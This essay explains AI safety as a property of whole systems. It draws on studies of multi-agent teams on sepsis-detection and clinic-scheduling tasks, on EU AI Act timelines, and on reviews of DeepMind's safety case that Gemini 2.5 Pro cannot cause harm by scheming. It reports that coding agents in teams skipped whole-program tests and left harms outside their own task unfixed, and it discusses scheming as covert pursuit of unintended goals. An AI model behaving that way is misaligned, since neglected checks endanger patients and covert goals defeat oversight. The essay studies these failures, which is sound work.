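Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Anthropic models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and arrangement. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software, which means 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1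 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and those who noticed missed patients were less likely to fix the problem if it lay outside their own task. Across all five models, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points over teams, which shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, which may have strengthened the measured link between behaviour and outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

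Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had been told to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, raised the share of cases caught to 26 percentage points above the ordinary team's. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager increased the gain to 32 points. The model was the same throughout, so the gains came entirely from its instructions and role. They fit Leveson's view that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact.

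On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer who had tested only single agents could not have predicted either result, and one who had tested teams only on the recommender would have badly underestimated the problem with sepsis.

The study tested only one company's models, and its tasks forced a conflict that real projects may avoid. On the recommender task, half of the 90 test articles were misinformation, so any list of 50 would have exceeded the 5 percent limit. In ten further tasks on writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the newer models. The single agents were also not necessarily right about sepsis, since catching more cases cost more money. But the same model, given the same warning that a missed case is fatal,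 acted on it very differently depending on its place in the system.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

In the sepsis study, the agents in a team had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that act for different people who share something, such as a clinic's calendar. It compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, using up to five models in 77 scenarios.

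In the clinic, urgent patients call when every appointment is taken. An agent succeeds if it books the patient before their deadline, by moving a routine appointment, and finds the displaced patient another time. In half of the 24 scenarios, callers give all the facts about the urgency in one call. In the other half, the facts arrive over two to five calls. The table shows the percentage of successes for teams whose agents could message one another:

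| Model | One agent, facts together | Team, facts together | One agent, facts in pieces | Team, facts in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

When the facts arrived together, most of the models usually recognised an urgent case and acted on it, which supports the objection. But this ability helps only if the information reaches the agent that makes the booking. Splitting the facts reduced the success rate of GPT-5.6-sol by 4 points when one agent handled every call, but by 36 points when each patient had a separate agent.

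For 57 percent of the patients whom the Opus 5 teams failed in the split scenarios, the agent handling the case had all the facts, so missing information was not the only problem. These agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions that included a rule against this raised the teams' success rate over all 24 scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. A single agent without the instructions reached 84.3 percent, so a team can do better than one such agent if someone tells it what the clinic requires.

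Another environment shows that a model can rank stakes well when it sees all of them. Four users each wanted a software fix included before a deadline, and there was not enough time for all four. Where two fixes were merged, a single agent put the more valuable one first in 97 to 100 percent of pairs. Teams did so in 19 to 49 percent, no better than chance. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible value as a single agent and 30 percent as a team.

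In the personal assistant environment, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one member had a special request. Some requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In at least 94 percent of team runs, the request was sent to the agent that completed the order, but it was in that agent's context in only 47 to 67 percent. When the request was missing from the context, the order met it about half as often.

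Paliskara and colleagues then added a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. When they repeated failed runs with the check, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent when they repeated them without it. The check is outside the model, but it works by putting the stakes into the model's input, so it would do little for a model that ignored them.

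### Rules for the model and rules for the use

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* explains. A system's intended purpose largely determines its risk class. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, gives the example of credit scoring, which the Act lists as high-risk. The same entry in the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A bank could build both on one language model, and only the credit-scoring one would be subject to the extra duties for high-risk systems.

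For now, European regulators can enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models but not its main duties for high-risk uses. The EU's AI Office gained its full powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand information and impose fines, ComplexDiscovery reports. A 2026 amendment moved the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI used as a safety component, the date is 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

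Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that the model would need both an awareness of its situation and a human expert's skill at acting unnoticed to cause such harm, and that it lacked at least one of these. Claims of this kind are the best case for treating safety as a property of the model, because if a model cannot do something in any setting, nobody has to list the settings.

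*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The safety case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The phrase could have meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. The reviewers recommended that developers describe both the system and its environment, and cited Leveson and Thomas for one way to do this.

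They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. The people involved had access to systems where one mistake could spread quickly, and ordinary checks failed. A model with the same access could do similar damage by mistake, even if it was poor at scheming.

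Assessing the whole system also has a weakness when the model belongs to another company. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the provider may update a model without notice, so the owner of a product cannot freeze the configuration it tested. A hospital that tests its software in March can't assume the results still hold if the provider replaces the model in April. The hospital needs the provider to announce changes, or to keep the old version available until the hospital has tested the new one.
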